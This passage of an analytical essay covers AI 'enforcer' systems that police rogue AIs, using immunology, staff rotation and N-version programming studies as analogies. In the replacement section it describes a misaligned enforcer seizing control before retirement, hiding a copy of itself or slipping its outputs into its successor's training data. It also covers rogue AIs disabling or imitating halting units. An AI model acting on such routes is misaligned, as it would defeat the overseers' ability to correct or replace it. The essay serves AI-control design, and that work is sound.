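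Once a T cell is active, it and its descendants can kill without a new second signal for each target. This lets the body respond quickly after a slow start. A human could likewise authorise action against one strain of rogue AI and let enforcers stop each copy without asking again. But one mistaken authorisation could then cause thousands of wrong shutdowns, so each authorisation would need narrow terms and an early review.

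### Regulatory T cells

Some T cells specialise in restraining other T cells. Immunologists proposed such "suppressor" cells in the 1970s, but the idea lost support in the 1980s, when researchers found that a stretch of DNA thought to help define them did not exist. Shimon Sakaguchi revived the idea with an experiment published in 1995. He and his colleagues took T cells from healthy mice, removed those with a surface marker called CD25, and injected the rest into mice that lacked T cells. The recipients developed autoimmune disease in the thyroid, stomach, joints and other organs. If the researchers injected the CD25 cells soon enough afterwards, the disease did not develop.

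Researchers found the gene behind these cells by studying a mutant strain of mice. Staff at the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee noticed the strain in the 1940s and named it scurfy. Its males died of a severe autoimmune disease. Mary Brunkow and Fred Ramsdell later narrowed the search for the mutation to about 20 genes and found it in the last one they examined. Two extra letters of DNA had disabled the gene, which they named Foxp3. Adding a working copy protected the mice.

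In 2001 Brunkow, Ramsdell and their colleagues showed that mutations in the human version of the gene, FOXP3, cause IPEX, a disease in which the immune system attacks several organs. It kills young boys unless they receive a stem cell transplant. Sakaguchi's team then showed that Foxp3 was active in the CD25 cells and that inserting it into ordinary T cells turned them into regulatory ones. Brunkow, Ramsdell and Sakaguchi shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine.

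The engineering equivalent of a regulatory T cell would be a halting unit, an AI system whose only power is to pause other enforcers. It could not shut down a suspected rogue AI, seize a machine or copy itself. Its worst mistake would be to pause an enforcer wrongly and let a rogue AI escape, whereas if a second ordinary enforcer did the watching, both could attack the wrong target. In the thymus, some T cells that bind strongly to the body's own molecules become regulatory cells. Similarly, if an enforcer kept attacking a hospital's software in tests, a developer could retrain it as a halting unit that recognises when other enforcers are attacking that software.

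Retraining an ordinary enforcer as a halting unit might not last. Regulatory cells made from ordinary T cells in the laboratory generally keep FOXP3 switched on less stably than those from the thymus, according to the Nobel Prize background paper. A halting unit that differed from an ordinary enforcer only in its instructions could similarly revert if someone changed those instructions, so the owner should also deny the unit the access it would need to attack.

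Scurfy and IPEX show the danger of depending on one mechanism, since a fault in a single gene is enough to cause a fatal disease. In effect, immune cells are free to attack when signals from regulatory cells stop. Engineers could reverse this default by letting enforcers act only while they received a regular signal from a working halting unit. If the halting units failed, the enforcers would stop instead of acting without restraint. This design would also make the halting units an obvious target for rogue AIs, because disabling them would disable every enforcer that depended on them.

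### What happens when doctors release the brakes

T cells also carry receptors that restrain them. One, CTLA-4, binds to the same molecules that provide the second signal through CD28. Another, PD-1, responds to PD-L1, a molecule that some tumours display. Drugs called checkpoint inhibitors block these restraining signals so that T cells attack cancer more strongly. They have greatly improved survival in several cancers, including melanoma, but they also let T cells attack healthy organs.

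*The clinical characteristics, mechanism and management of immune checkpoint inhibitor-related arthritis*, a 2026 review, cites a systematic review of randomised trials for the rates of severe immune side effects. *Immunotherapy in Endometrial Cancer*, from the same year, reports how often they kill:

| Brake that the drugs block | Patients with severe immune side effects | Patients who die from them |
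|---|---|---|
| PD-1 or PD-L1 | 14% | 0.36–0.38% |
| CTLA-4 | 34% | 1.08% |
| Combined treatment | 55% | Up to 1.23% |

The rates depend on what researchers count. *Immunotherapy in Endometrial Cancer* gives much lower figures for severe effects, 7.1% for drugs against PD-1 and 21.5% for those against CTLA-4. *Immune-related adverse events with PD-1/PD-L1 inhibitors* cites an analysis of 125 trials in which 66% of patients had at least one side effect of any severity. The most common was fatigue, which does not necessarily mean that T cells had attacked an organ.

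Even so, the drugs show that many people carry T cells that could harm them if not actively restrained. For example, *Key immune checkpoint inhibitor-associated toxicities* (Lu, Song et al., 2026) reports that the thymus may not display enough of one heart-muscle protein, so T cells that target it survive. These cells usually do no harm, but when a drug lifts the restraint, they can inflame the heart. This happens in fewer than 2% of patients but is often fatal. The equivalent for enforcers would be a hospital program missing from the test library. The omission might go unnoticed for years, until the owner suspended second authorisations during an outbreak of rogue AI.

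Restoring the brakes does not always end the attack. Lu and colleagues describe a loop in which active T cells cause tissues to release signals that attract more T cells, and the attack can spread to other molecules in the same organ. They think this helps explain why some side effects persist or return after treatment stops. Enforcers could enter a similar loop if each program they shut down made them more suspicious of every program that had communicated with it. An owner who relaxed the rules in an emergency should therefore plan both to restore the rules and to review the suspicions that built up during the emergency.

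The benefits and harms are also hard to separate. Patients who suffer immune side effects usually respond better to treatment, perhaps because releasing T cells from restraint causes both. An owner who tightened the restraints on enforcers should similarly expect them to miss some rogue AIs.

Tumours can benefit from this restraint, because regulatory T cells gather inside many of them and suppress the immune attack. Researchers are testing antibodies that remove these cells by targeting CCR8, a marker they carry. A rogue AI could gain similar protection from halting units, either by breaking into one or by imitating a system the units had learned to protect. Owners could limit this by making every pause expire after a fixed time, such as an hour, unless a person renewed it. They could also let investigators continue to examine a target during a pause, while enforcers could not attack it.

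### Negative selection in computers

Computer scientists began copying the thymus long before anyone proposed AI enforcers. Programs that borrow mechanisms from immunity are known as artificial immune systems. In *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (1994), Stephanie Forrest and colleagues introduced the negative-selection algorithm, which looks for unauthorised changes to files:

1. Collect the legitimate data and cut it into short strings of equal length. This is "self".
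2. Generate random strings of the same length as candidate detectors.
3. Discard any candidate that matches a string in self. Two strings match if they agree in at least r neighbouring positions.
4. Compare the remaining detectors with the data from then on. Any match means that something has changed.

The method looked promising because it needed no examples of attacks and could therefore detect a virus nobody had seen before. Each computer could also have a different set of detectors, so an attacker who learned to evade one set would not automatically evade the rest. Forrest and colleagues successfully tested it on files infected with a computer virus.

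The difficulty comes from discarding candidates. If a random detector matches any given string with probability P, and self contains N unrelated strings, the share of candidates that survives is (1 − P)ᴺ. This falls exponentially as N grows. The table shows how many random candidates the algorithm must generate, on average, to have a 95% chance of detecting one foreign string:

| Strings in self | Chance that a detector matches a given string | Detectors needed | Candidates to generate |
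|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8,100 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 66 million |
| 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 trillion |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 81,000 |

As the bottom row shows, more specific detectors avoid the explosion, but the computer needs ten times as many and must compare each one with everything it monitors. Jungwon Kim and Peter Bentley tried the algorithm on network traffic in 2001 and found that generating enough detectors would take too long to be practical. Later researchers, including Michael Elberfeld and Johannes Textor, found ways to get the same answers without listing the detectors one by one, so the time needed to generate them is no longer a decisive objection.

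Some foreign strings are still undetectable because every detector that would match them also matches something in self. An intruder assembled from pieces of legitimate files can escape detection this way. Yu and colleagues think the body avoids similar gaps by keeping some dangerous T cells and restraining them.

The algorithm also relies on candidates being easy to replace. A computer can discard millions of short strings, and the thymus can discard more than nine-tenths of its T cells, but no company could train 20 large AI models to keep one. Developers would instead have to retrain most enforcers that failed, and Shao and colleagues' experiments suggest that retraining may remove only part of the fault. Negative selection is a better model for the small, specialised detectors that an enforcer might use than for the enforcer itself.

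### Where the comparison breaks down

The body's own molecules stay much the same for decades, whereas legitimate software changes every day. If 1% of the programs in a test library changed each day, about 63% would have changed after 100 days. An enforcer that passed its test in January could treat a routine update in April as an intruder. Developers would have to keep updating the library and retesting enforcers already in service, which the thymus cannot do with T cells that have left it.

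Even the immune system has trouble when the body it protects changes. During pregnancy, regulatory T cells help prevent it from rejecting the foetus, which carries molecules foreign to the mother. One woman in Yu and colleagues' study had recently given birth to a son, and about 1 in 350 of her killer T cells recognised the male fragment, roughly 200 times the average among the other women. Software has one advantage here, because a publisher can cryptographically sign an update to show where it came from, though this would not help if a rogue AI had stolen the publisher's key.

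The body can also lose many healthy cells to a mistaken attack and replace most of them, so a T cell that kills a few by accident does little harm. An AI enforcer that wrongly shuts down a hospital's only records system does much more. T cells also can't tell when they are being tested in the thymus, whereas a capable enforcer might recognise a test.

Unlike AI enforcers, T cells also share the body's fate. Cancer shows that a shared fate does not always restrain cells within one lifetime, but over hundreds of millions of years, animals whose restraints worked badly left fewer offspring. Natural selection could therefore balance attack against restraint over an enormous number of trials. Designers of AI enforcers would have far fewer trials, and a single failed trial could harm everyone who relied on the fleet.

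The effects of selection on a person's T cells over a lifetime also end with that person, because children inherit the DNA segments from which receptors are made but not their parents' T cells. A company that trains each enforcer partly on the previous one has no such break between generations unless it creates one.

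## Replacing enforcers on a fixed schedule

The simplest way to create a break between generations is to give every enforcer a fixed term, after which its owner replaces it however well it has done. People often call this rotation, but the word covers four different measures:

| What the owner does | What this removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the enforcer to new targets | Its familiarity and arrangements with the old ones | Its weights and memory |
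| Restarts it without its accumulated memory | Drift stored in its notes | Drift in its weights |
| Restores an approved earlier version | Every change since the approval | Any fault that people missed when they approved it |
| Replaces it with a newly trained model | Whatever the new training does not carry over | Whatever passes through weights, data or graders |

Moving an enforcer deals with entrenchment, the influence it gains by staying in one place. For example, an enforcer might agree to ignore a rogue AI in return for tips about others, since the tips would raise its enforcement score. Moving the enforcer ends this arrangement, but the enforcer remains willing to make similar ones elsewhere.

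Restarting an enforcer helps only if the drift is in its notes. A restart should have fixed the customer-service agent that granted refunds in Shao and colleagues' study, but it would not have helped the study's models that trained themselves. Restoring an approved version removes both kinds of drift, but the enforcer then knows nothing about rogue AIs that appeared after the approval. A newly trained model can learn about them, but it may also learn its predecessor's faults.

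None of the four measures takes back the chips, passwords and legal powers that enforcers have gathered. A successor normally inherits everything attached to the job, so power can accumulate in the post even though its holders are replaced.

### How much drift a term limit allows

Suppose that an enforcer drifts by an amount D during its term, and that its successor starts with a fraction h of the total. Drift is D at the end of the first term, D + hD at the end of the second, and D + hD + h²D at the end of the third. If h is below 1, it settles at:

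end-of-term drift = D/(1 − h)

The table gives the drift in multiples of D:

| Share inherited (h) | After 5 terms | After 10 terms | After 50 terms | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 18.5 | 20 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 | No limit |

In the earlier example where average aggressiveness rose from 0.30 to 0.50 over ten versions, h was 1. If each successor had inherited only 80% of the drift, aggressiveness would never have passed 0.40.

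A term limit therefore works only to the extent that it stops new enforcers from inheriting their predecessors' drift. Owners may also find it hard to tell early on how well it does this, since after five terms a lineage that inherits 95% of its drift looks much like one that inherits all of it.

Shorter terms help if h is below 1, because less drift builds up in each. They do not reduce the drift caused by bias in choosing successors. Suppose an enforcer drifts by 0.1 a month, and at every handover the owner picks a candidate 0.3 harsher than the average one. With h at 0.8, drift settles at 7.5 if terms last a year and at 2 if they last a month. Without the bias, it would settle at 6 and 0.5. With h at 1, drift grows by 4.8 a year under monthly replacement and by 1.5 under yearly replacement, because the owner makes the biased choice twelve times as often.

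The formula assumes that drift always goes in the same direction and at the same speed. If its direction were random, much of it would cancel out, and with h at 0.8 the typical distance from the starting point would settle at about 1.7 times one term's drift instead of 5 times. Drift could also speed up as it accumulates. If each enforcer drifted by D plus a quarter of the drift it had inherited, a handover that removed 20% would offset only the extra quarter. D would still be added every term, so the total would grow without limit.

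Nobody has measured h for enforcers. A developer could estimate it by training a harmless habit, such as an odd turn of phrase, into an enforcer, building its successor in the usual way, and testing how much of the habit survives. The developer would have to test the successor's behaviour, because subliminal learning can pass on a trait through data that shows no sign of it. Traits may pass on at different rates, so one habit would give only a rough estimate.

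Skill accumulates in the same way. If an enforcer gains a fixed amount of skill each term and its successor inherits 80% of the total, skill levels off at five times the amount gained in one term. If successors inherited nothing, four-fifths of that would be lost. To pass on the skill without the drift, owners could try giving successors only records that people have checked, such as confirmed captures and the evidence for them.

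### Evidence from rotating people

The best-known experiment on rotation concerns bribery. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested, with students in Bonn, the regular staff rotation that the German government had ordered for sensitive posts. Abbink published a journal article on the experiment, *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, in 2004.

In each of 30 rounds, a student playing a firm could offer a student playing an official between 1 and 9 talers, the experiment's currency. The instructions never mentioned bribery. An official who accepted received three times the offer, but accepting also carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose all their earnings and have to stop. The official then made either an honest decision, which gave both players 36 talers, or a manipulated one, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30 and cost each of the 16 other participants 3.

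In a single meeting, a purely selfish official would keep the bribe and decide honestly, so a selfish firm would offer nothing. Abbink compared pairs who stayed together for all 30 rounds with players whom the computer matched at random in every round:

| | Fixed pairs | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers |
| Rounds with a manipulated decision | 43.3% | 14.3% |
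| Average payoff per player per round | 29.59 talers | 32.22 talers |

Manipulated decisions fell more than bribes did because officials who took bribes also helped firms in return less often. Firms could no longer reward a helpful official in the next round.

Abbink took the fixed-pair results from an earlier experiment with the same rules, so he did not randomly assign students to the two versions. Later experiments broadly agree with his. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed to returning bribes. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer bad decisions. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* reports that officials in both countries returned favours less often to strangers, and that German firms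 also bribed strangers less.

These experiments are evidence for moving enforcers to new targets, not for replacing them, because Abbink's officials changed partners but kept their characters and memories. The case for moving enforcers is also weaker if they are copies of one model. Abbink suggests that rotation may deter bribery partly because a firm cannot predict how an unfamiliar official will behave, but a rogue AI that had learned to bargain with one copy could expect the next to respond in much the same way.

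Evidence from real workplaces is harder to get. Customs services rotate officials between offices, and U4, an anti-corruption research centre, cites estimates that corruption takes 30% or more of customs revenue in some developing countries. But Abbink points out that corruption is hard to measure before and after a rotation scheme begins. Governments also tend to introduce such schemes after scandals, when officials are more careful anyway.

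The drawbacks of scheduled replacement are clearer in auditing. The European Union generally makes large listed companies change their audit firm after ten years, while American law requires only the partner in charge to change, after five. More carries over under the American rule, because the new partner inherits the firm's files, methods and colleagues. In 2004 Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy reported that fraudulent accounts in the United States were more common in an auditor's first three years with a client, and found no sign that they became more common after long relationships. New auditors may miss what experienced ones would catch, but companies with something to hide may also be more likely to change auditors.

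Replacing many staff can also damage a service. Mitra Akhtari, Diana Moreira and Laura Trucco compared Brazilian towns where a new party had narrowly won the mayor's office with towns where it had narrowly lost. New parties replaced more school staff, and test scores in the schools they ran fell by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations. There was no such fall in schools they did not run, so staff turnover is a likely cause, though new mayors may also have changed other things in their own schools.

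An AI enforcer could avoid some of these losses, because its owner can copy files in seconds and a model does not need years at university. But its knowledge of which odd-looking programs on a network are harmless may exist only in its memory. If the owner deleted that memory to remove drift, the successor would produce more false positives while it learned.

### Who runs the handover

Someone has to decide when an enforcer's term ends, train the candidates, choose one and transfer the passwords. If the people who do this stay while enforcers are replaced, rotation shifts power towards those people.

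Many American states adopted term limits for legislators in the 1990s. In 2002, John Carey and colleagues surveyed legislators in all 50 states and found that the limits had almost no effect on what kinds of people won office, but that governors and civil servants gained influence where legislators had to leave. The evidence for the second finding is weaker because it rests on legislators' own impressions of who held power. Replacing AI enforcers on a fixed schedule could likewise bring in enforcers similar to the old ones and give permanent staff more power.

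Control over when an enforcer is replaced is also a source of power. Lakshmi Iyer and Anandi Mani found in a 2012 study of senior Indian civil servants that politicians used frequent transfers to control them. Skill helped officials reach important posts, but so did belonging to the caste that supported the ruling party. An owner who could replace an AI enforcer at any moment could remove one that had started to investigate the owner's systems.

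A fixed schedule limits that discretion only if people keep to it. J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI and its forerunner from 1924 until he died in 1972, and in 1976 Congress limited later directors to one ten-year term. In 2011 it let Robert Mueller stay for two more years. In 2017 President Trump dismissed James Comey less than four years into his term. A rule for AI enforcers could require an outside body to approve any extension or early replacement and publish its reasons. Emergencies would need an exception, so that an enforcer attacking a hospital, for example, could be stopped without waiting for approval.

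The outgoing enforcer should have as little part in the handover as possible, because it could favour successors like itself, as the Janissaries favoured their sons. A separate team could run the tests and check the enforcer's records before passing them to the successor. That team would hold much of the power over what enforcers become, so its members might need fixed terms too.

### Acting before replacement

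Planned replacement gives an enforcer with its own aims a reason to act on them before its term ends. In an interview with the philosopher Toby Ord for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin suggested that a misaligned AI might have to go rogue as soon as it had any chance of success, because within months its makers would replace it with a stronger model that had different goals.

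Ord agreed that older arguments had assumed an AI could wait until it was sure to win and would still be the same entity when it did. His counterexample was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI planned to retire a few months after its release. He added that a system with only weeks left might attempt something smaller, such as taking over the laboratory for those weeks to give itself a higher reward. This assumes a misaligned system that can plan for its own future. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) acknowledges that some models have resisted replacement in tests.

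A misaligned enforcer's incentive to seize control before it is replaced depends on whether its successor will share its aims. Suppose an attempt would have a 10% chance of succeeding now and a 50% chance in a year. If failing carries no extra penalty, waiting is better only if there is more than a 20% chance that the enforcer, or a successor with the same aims, will still be in place then. An enforcer whose successors inherit its aims therefore has less reason to act early. Successors that inherit nothing from the enforcers they replace are the best protection against drift, but they also give a misaligned enforcer the strongest reason to act early.

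Instead of revolting, an enforcer due for replacement could try to make the replacement less complete, for example by hiding a copy of itself or slipping its own outputs into its successor's training data. This would be harder to notice and might look like ordinary record-keeping.

An early attempt may still be less dangerous than a late one, because the system has had less time to gather power and a failure would warn everyone else. Ord doubts that people would always heed the warning, since they might find a feeble attempt endearing, as if a toddler had tried to deceive them, or conclude from one successful defence that the defences always work. Unlike ordinary models, enforcers have dangerous access from their first day, so an early attempt by one might not be feeble.

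One reply is to train models to accept replacement. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the code would forbid them from ever resisting correction or shutdown and would count any breach as a failure. Microsoft asked for public comments over six weeks and plans to use the code in training afterwards. According to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026), the code should guide models from 2027.

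There is no evidence yet of how well this will work. Acceptance of shutdown can drift like any other trait, so an owner would have to test it in every version. Rogue AIs also have an interest in switching enforcers off, so an enforcer has to obey a stop order from an authorised person but ignore a forged one. An enforcer that had drifted might treat genuine orders as forgeries. A hardware switch would avoid relying on the enforcer's judgement.

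Another reply is to make retirement less final. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all models it releases publicly or uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi thought these steps went beyond anything other AI laboratories were doing. Anthropic also interviews models before they retire and records their preferences about future models, without promising to act on them. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement and asked for a standard interview process, which Anthropic then developed. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process.

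Anthropic's reasons for preserving models include their possible welfare, whereas Microsoft's draft rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare. Whichever company is right, preservation could reduce a model's incentive to resist replacement if the model acts as though its own survival matters. It would do little to deter resistance from an enforcer that cared only about stopping rogue AIs, because the enforcer couldn't stop any while in storage. Asking a retiring enforcer what its successor should be like also gives it a little influence over the successor, and it would have more if the owner acted on its answers. The stored weights would also need guarding, since a thief could put a retired enforcer back to work.

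### Defence during a changeover

Rogue AIs could learn the schedule and attack during a handover, when the old enforcer has lost its access and the new one is still learning. Suppose an owner has ten enforcers, and each new one is only half as effective for its first two weeks. If the owner replaces all ten at once, the fleet drops to 50% of its strength for two weeks. If the owner replaces one a month, it never drops below 95%. The total loss is the same, but replacing them one at a time keeps the fleet too strong for a rogue AI that can only succeed when its strength is below 60%.

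Staggered terms also leave only one enforcer at a time close to replacement, so fewer have a reason to act together before they are replaced. But newcomers always join a fleet of older enforcers. If the newcomers learn from the older enforcers' shared notes, as recruits learned from older soldiers in the barracks, the inherited fraction rises.

The changeover also limits how short terms can be. Two weeks of reduced effectiveness take up about 4% of a one-year term but nearly a quarter of a two-month one. An owner has to weigh that loss against the extra drift that longer terms allow.

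Ord's suggestions for an emergency brake on AI would also help with planned handovers. He proposes that companies prepare to switch quickly from a faulty model to an earlier one, and rehearse the switch like a fire drill. An owner of enforcers could keep the previous version ready but without any access, and restore its access only if the new one failed. This would be unsafe if the owner had replaced the old version because of a serious fault.

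In 2014 Amy Starmer and colleagues reported that medical errors fell by 23% after junior doctors at nine paediatric training programmes in the United States and Canada adopted a standard procedure for handing over patients. The study compared results before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed. The equivalent for enforcers would be a standard list of open investigations, current pauses and known harmless oddities, which a person checks before the successor receives it.

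The two versions could also overlap. The old enforcer would keep working for its last month while the new one watched the same cases and recorded what it would have done, with no power to act. This would close most of the gap and show where the two disagree. But the owner might treat each disagreement as the new enforcer's mistake and retrain it until it matches the old one, which would pass on the drift that the term limit was meant to remove. People should therefore settle disagreements by investigating the target, without knowing which enforcer reached which verdict.

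## Using enforcers of different design

An old enforcer and its replacement can check each other only during a handover, while both are running. An owner could instead keep enforcers of different design running all the time. For example, three companies might each build one from their own base model and training data. If one enforcer missed a rogue AI, drifted towards harsher shutdowns or came under a rogue AI's control, the other two might not, and they could overrule or report it. This works only if the three tend to go wrong on different occasions. Engineers have tested that assumption on ordinary software since the 1980s.

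### N-version programming

In the late 1970s the computer scientists Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen proposed N-version programming. Several teams write the same program from one specification without discussing it. All the versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority answer. If each of three versions failed on one input in 1,000, and their failures were unrelated, two or more would fail together on about three inputs in a million.

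Avizienis's "fundamental conjecture" about the method was that separate teams would rarely make errors that coincide. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether versions fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18, of a program that read radar data and decided whether to launch a missile at an incoming object. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a more thoroughly tested 28th version.

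Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number expected if the programs failed independently.

| Versions that failed together | Inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
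| 8 | 2 |

Knight and Leveson could reject independence with 99% confidence if their test statistic exceeded 2.33, and it was 100.5. About half of the faults they found involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. The common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed appeared at both universities, so shared teaching does not explain them.

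Avizienis and several of his former students called the experiment a casual classroom exercise with too little testing, and argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where six teams used six programming languages. Of the 82 faults those teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

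In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA group had counted identical faults without testing whether the versions failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults differ. The UCLA specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, so the teams had less room to differ. A NASA group that included one of the critics later ran 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument on the narrow question of independence.

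Voting did help in their experiment, and they had never claimed otherwise. A single version failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, while a vote among three failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, concluded that diverse versions clearly improve reliability but that experts disagree about how much.

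Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for systems that must almost never fail, no experiment can justify assuming that differently designed programs fail independently. An owner therefore could not show by testing that three enforcers would never all miss the rogue AI that mattered most.

### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

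Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how teams that never communicate can still produce programs that fail together. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Because the teams work separately, the chance that two versions both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

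P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

If two versions failed independently, they would fail together at a rate of E[θ]². The variance, Var(θ), is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice they will fail together more often than that.

Suppose that the probability θ of a version failing is 0.5 on the hardest 1% of inputs and 0.001 on the rest. A single version then fails on 0.6% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on about 0.0036% of inputs, but they actually both fail on 0.25%, about 70 times as many. When one version fails, the other has a 42% chance of failing too.

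Adding voters may not help, because the result depends on whether most versions get the hard inputs right. The table keeps the other assumptions of the example and shows the expected number of wrong answers per 10,000 inputs:

| θ on hard inputs | One version | Majority of 3 | Majority of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50 | 35 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 70 | 65 | 83 |

In the bottom row, three versions are better than one but 21 are worse, because a large vote almost always gives the majority's answer, which is wrong on the hard inputs. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in some of their own examples. In another example, adding versions always helped, but reaching a very low failure rate took 17 versions instead of the five predicted by assuming that versions fail independently. They chose their figures for illustration, since nobody had measured how θ varied in real software.

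A rogue AI can also make detection harder by choosing its disguise. Hard inputs are rare in the example, but a rogue AI that found one could use it every time. Two enforcers would then both miss it 25% of the time on average, and a majority of three would miss it half the time.

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that must use different methods. If the methods have difficulty functions θ_A and θ_B, the formula becomes:

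P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Two versions built by different methods can fail together less often than independence predicts if the inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other, because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose 1% of inputs are still hard for each method. If half of these are hard for both methods, joint failures are 35 times as frequent as independence predicts. If none are, joint failures are less than a third as frequent as independence predicts.

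This is a reason for enforcers to use different kinds of evidence, not just come from different suppliers. One enforcer might inspect a program's code while another watches its network traffic, since a rogue AI that rewrote its code to look harmless would still have to communicate. Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to allocate methods for certain systems that need only one of their versions to work, but no comparably simple rule for two-out-of-three votes.

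### Language models from different developers

AI enforcers would probably run on large language models, and models from different developers make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that models gave to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often than other pairs, but nearly all pairs agreed more often than chance would predict.

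In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The variance formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) implies that N equally good forecasters whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more models with the same correlation would never raise that above 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

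More capable models seem to make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found this even after allowing for shared developers and architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, comparing each only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which scored how far models' responses deviated on 62 tasks, found some evidence against this. The deviations of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, were almost uncorrelated (0.12), while those of a weaker group had an average correlation of 0.90. This result covers only one pair of top models on one measure, so the larger studies deserve more weight, although they mostly tested older models on multiple-choice questions.

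Joint failures can become rarer even as errors become more correlated. *Three Ceilings* (2026) models the possibility that greater capability removes a model's individual errors faster than the errors it shares with other models. If the error rate fell from 1% to 0.1% while the shared part rose from half of all errors to 90%, joint errors would fall from 0.5% to 0.09%. Diversity would add less protection, but the owner would be safer overall, at least until rogue AIs learned to look for the shared errors.

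Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. Every model was wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2%, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted 2.1%. Seventeen cases are few, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but Chen also proves that no measure of how alike pairs are can determine how often a larger group will fail together. To find that rate, an owner would have to test the whole fleet on the same cases.

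The format of the task also affected whether all the models failed on the same question. At least one model correctly answered each question in a multiple-choice science test, but when Chen removed the answer options from 79 of the questions, no model could answer ten of them. Finding a hidden rogue AI is closer to answering questions without options.

Voting among models of unequal quality is often less accurate than using the best model alone. When Chen combined 15 models in every possible group of three, the majority vote on a hard set of questions was on average ten percentage points less accurate than the group's best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. However, an owner must first find out which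 enforcer is best, and that might change with each new kind of rogue AI. When Chen compared models of similar quality, three different models beat three attempts by the best one by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) is the closest test of the original N-version idea. It repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI programmers, using five coding systems and 23 models to write programs from the same specification in three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Across a million inputs, two or more of these 48 failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

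Many of the programs had the same fault. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, but a smaller circle can contain the points if they form a long, flat triangle. Using programs from different coding systems helped only a little. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% of those from the same coding system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of those from different systems.

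Voting still helped on average. Single programs failed 387 times per million inputs, and groups of three failed 131 times. But 27 of the 48 programs never failed, so an owner who could identify one of those would not have needed to vote. The groups of three that failed averaged about 416 failures, apparently because at least two of their members shared a fault.

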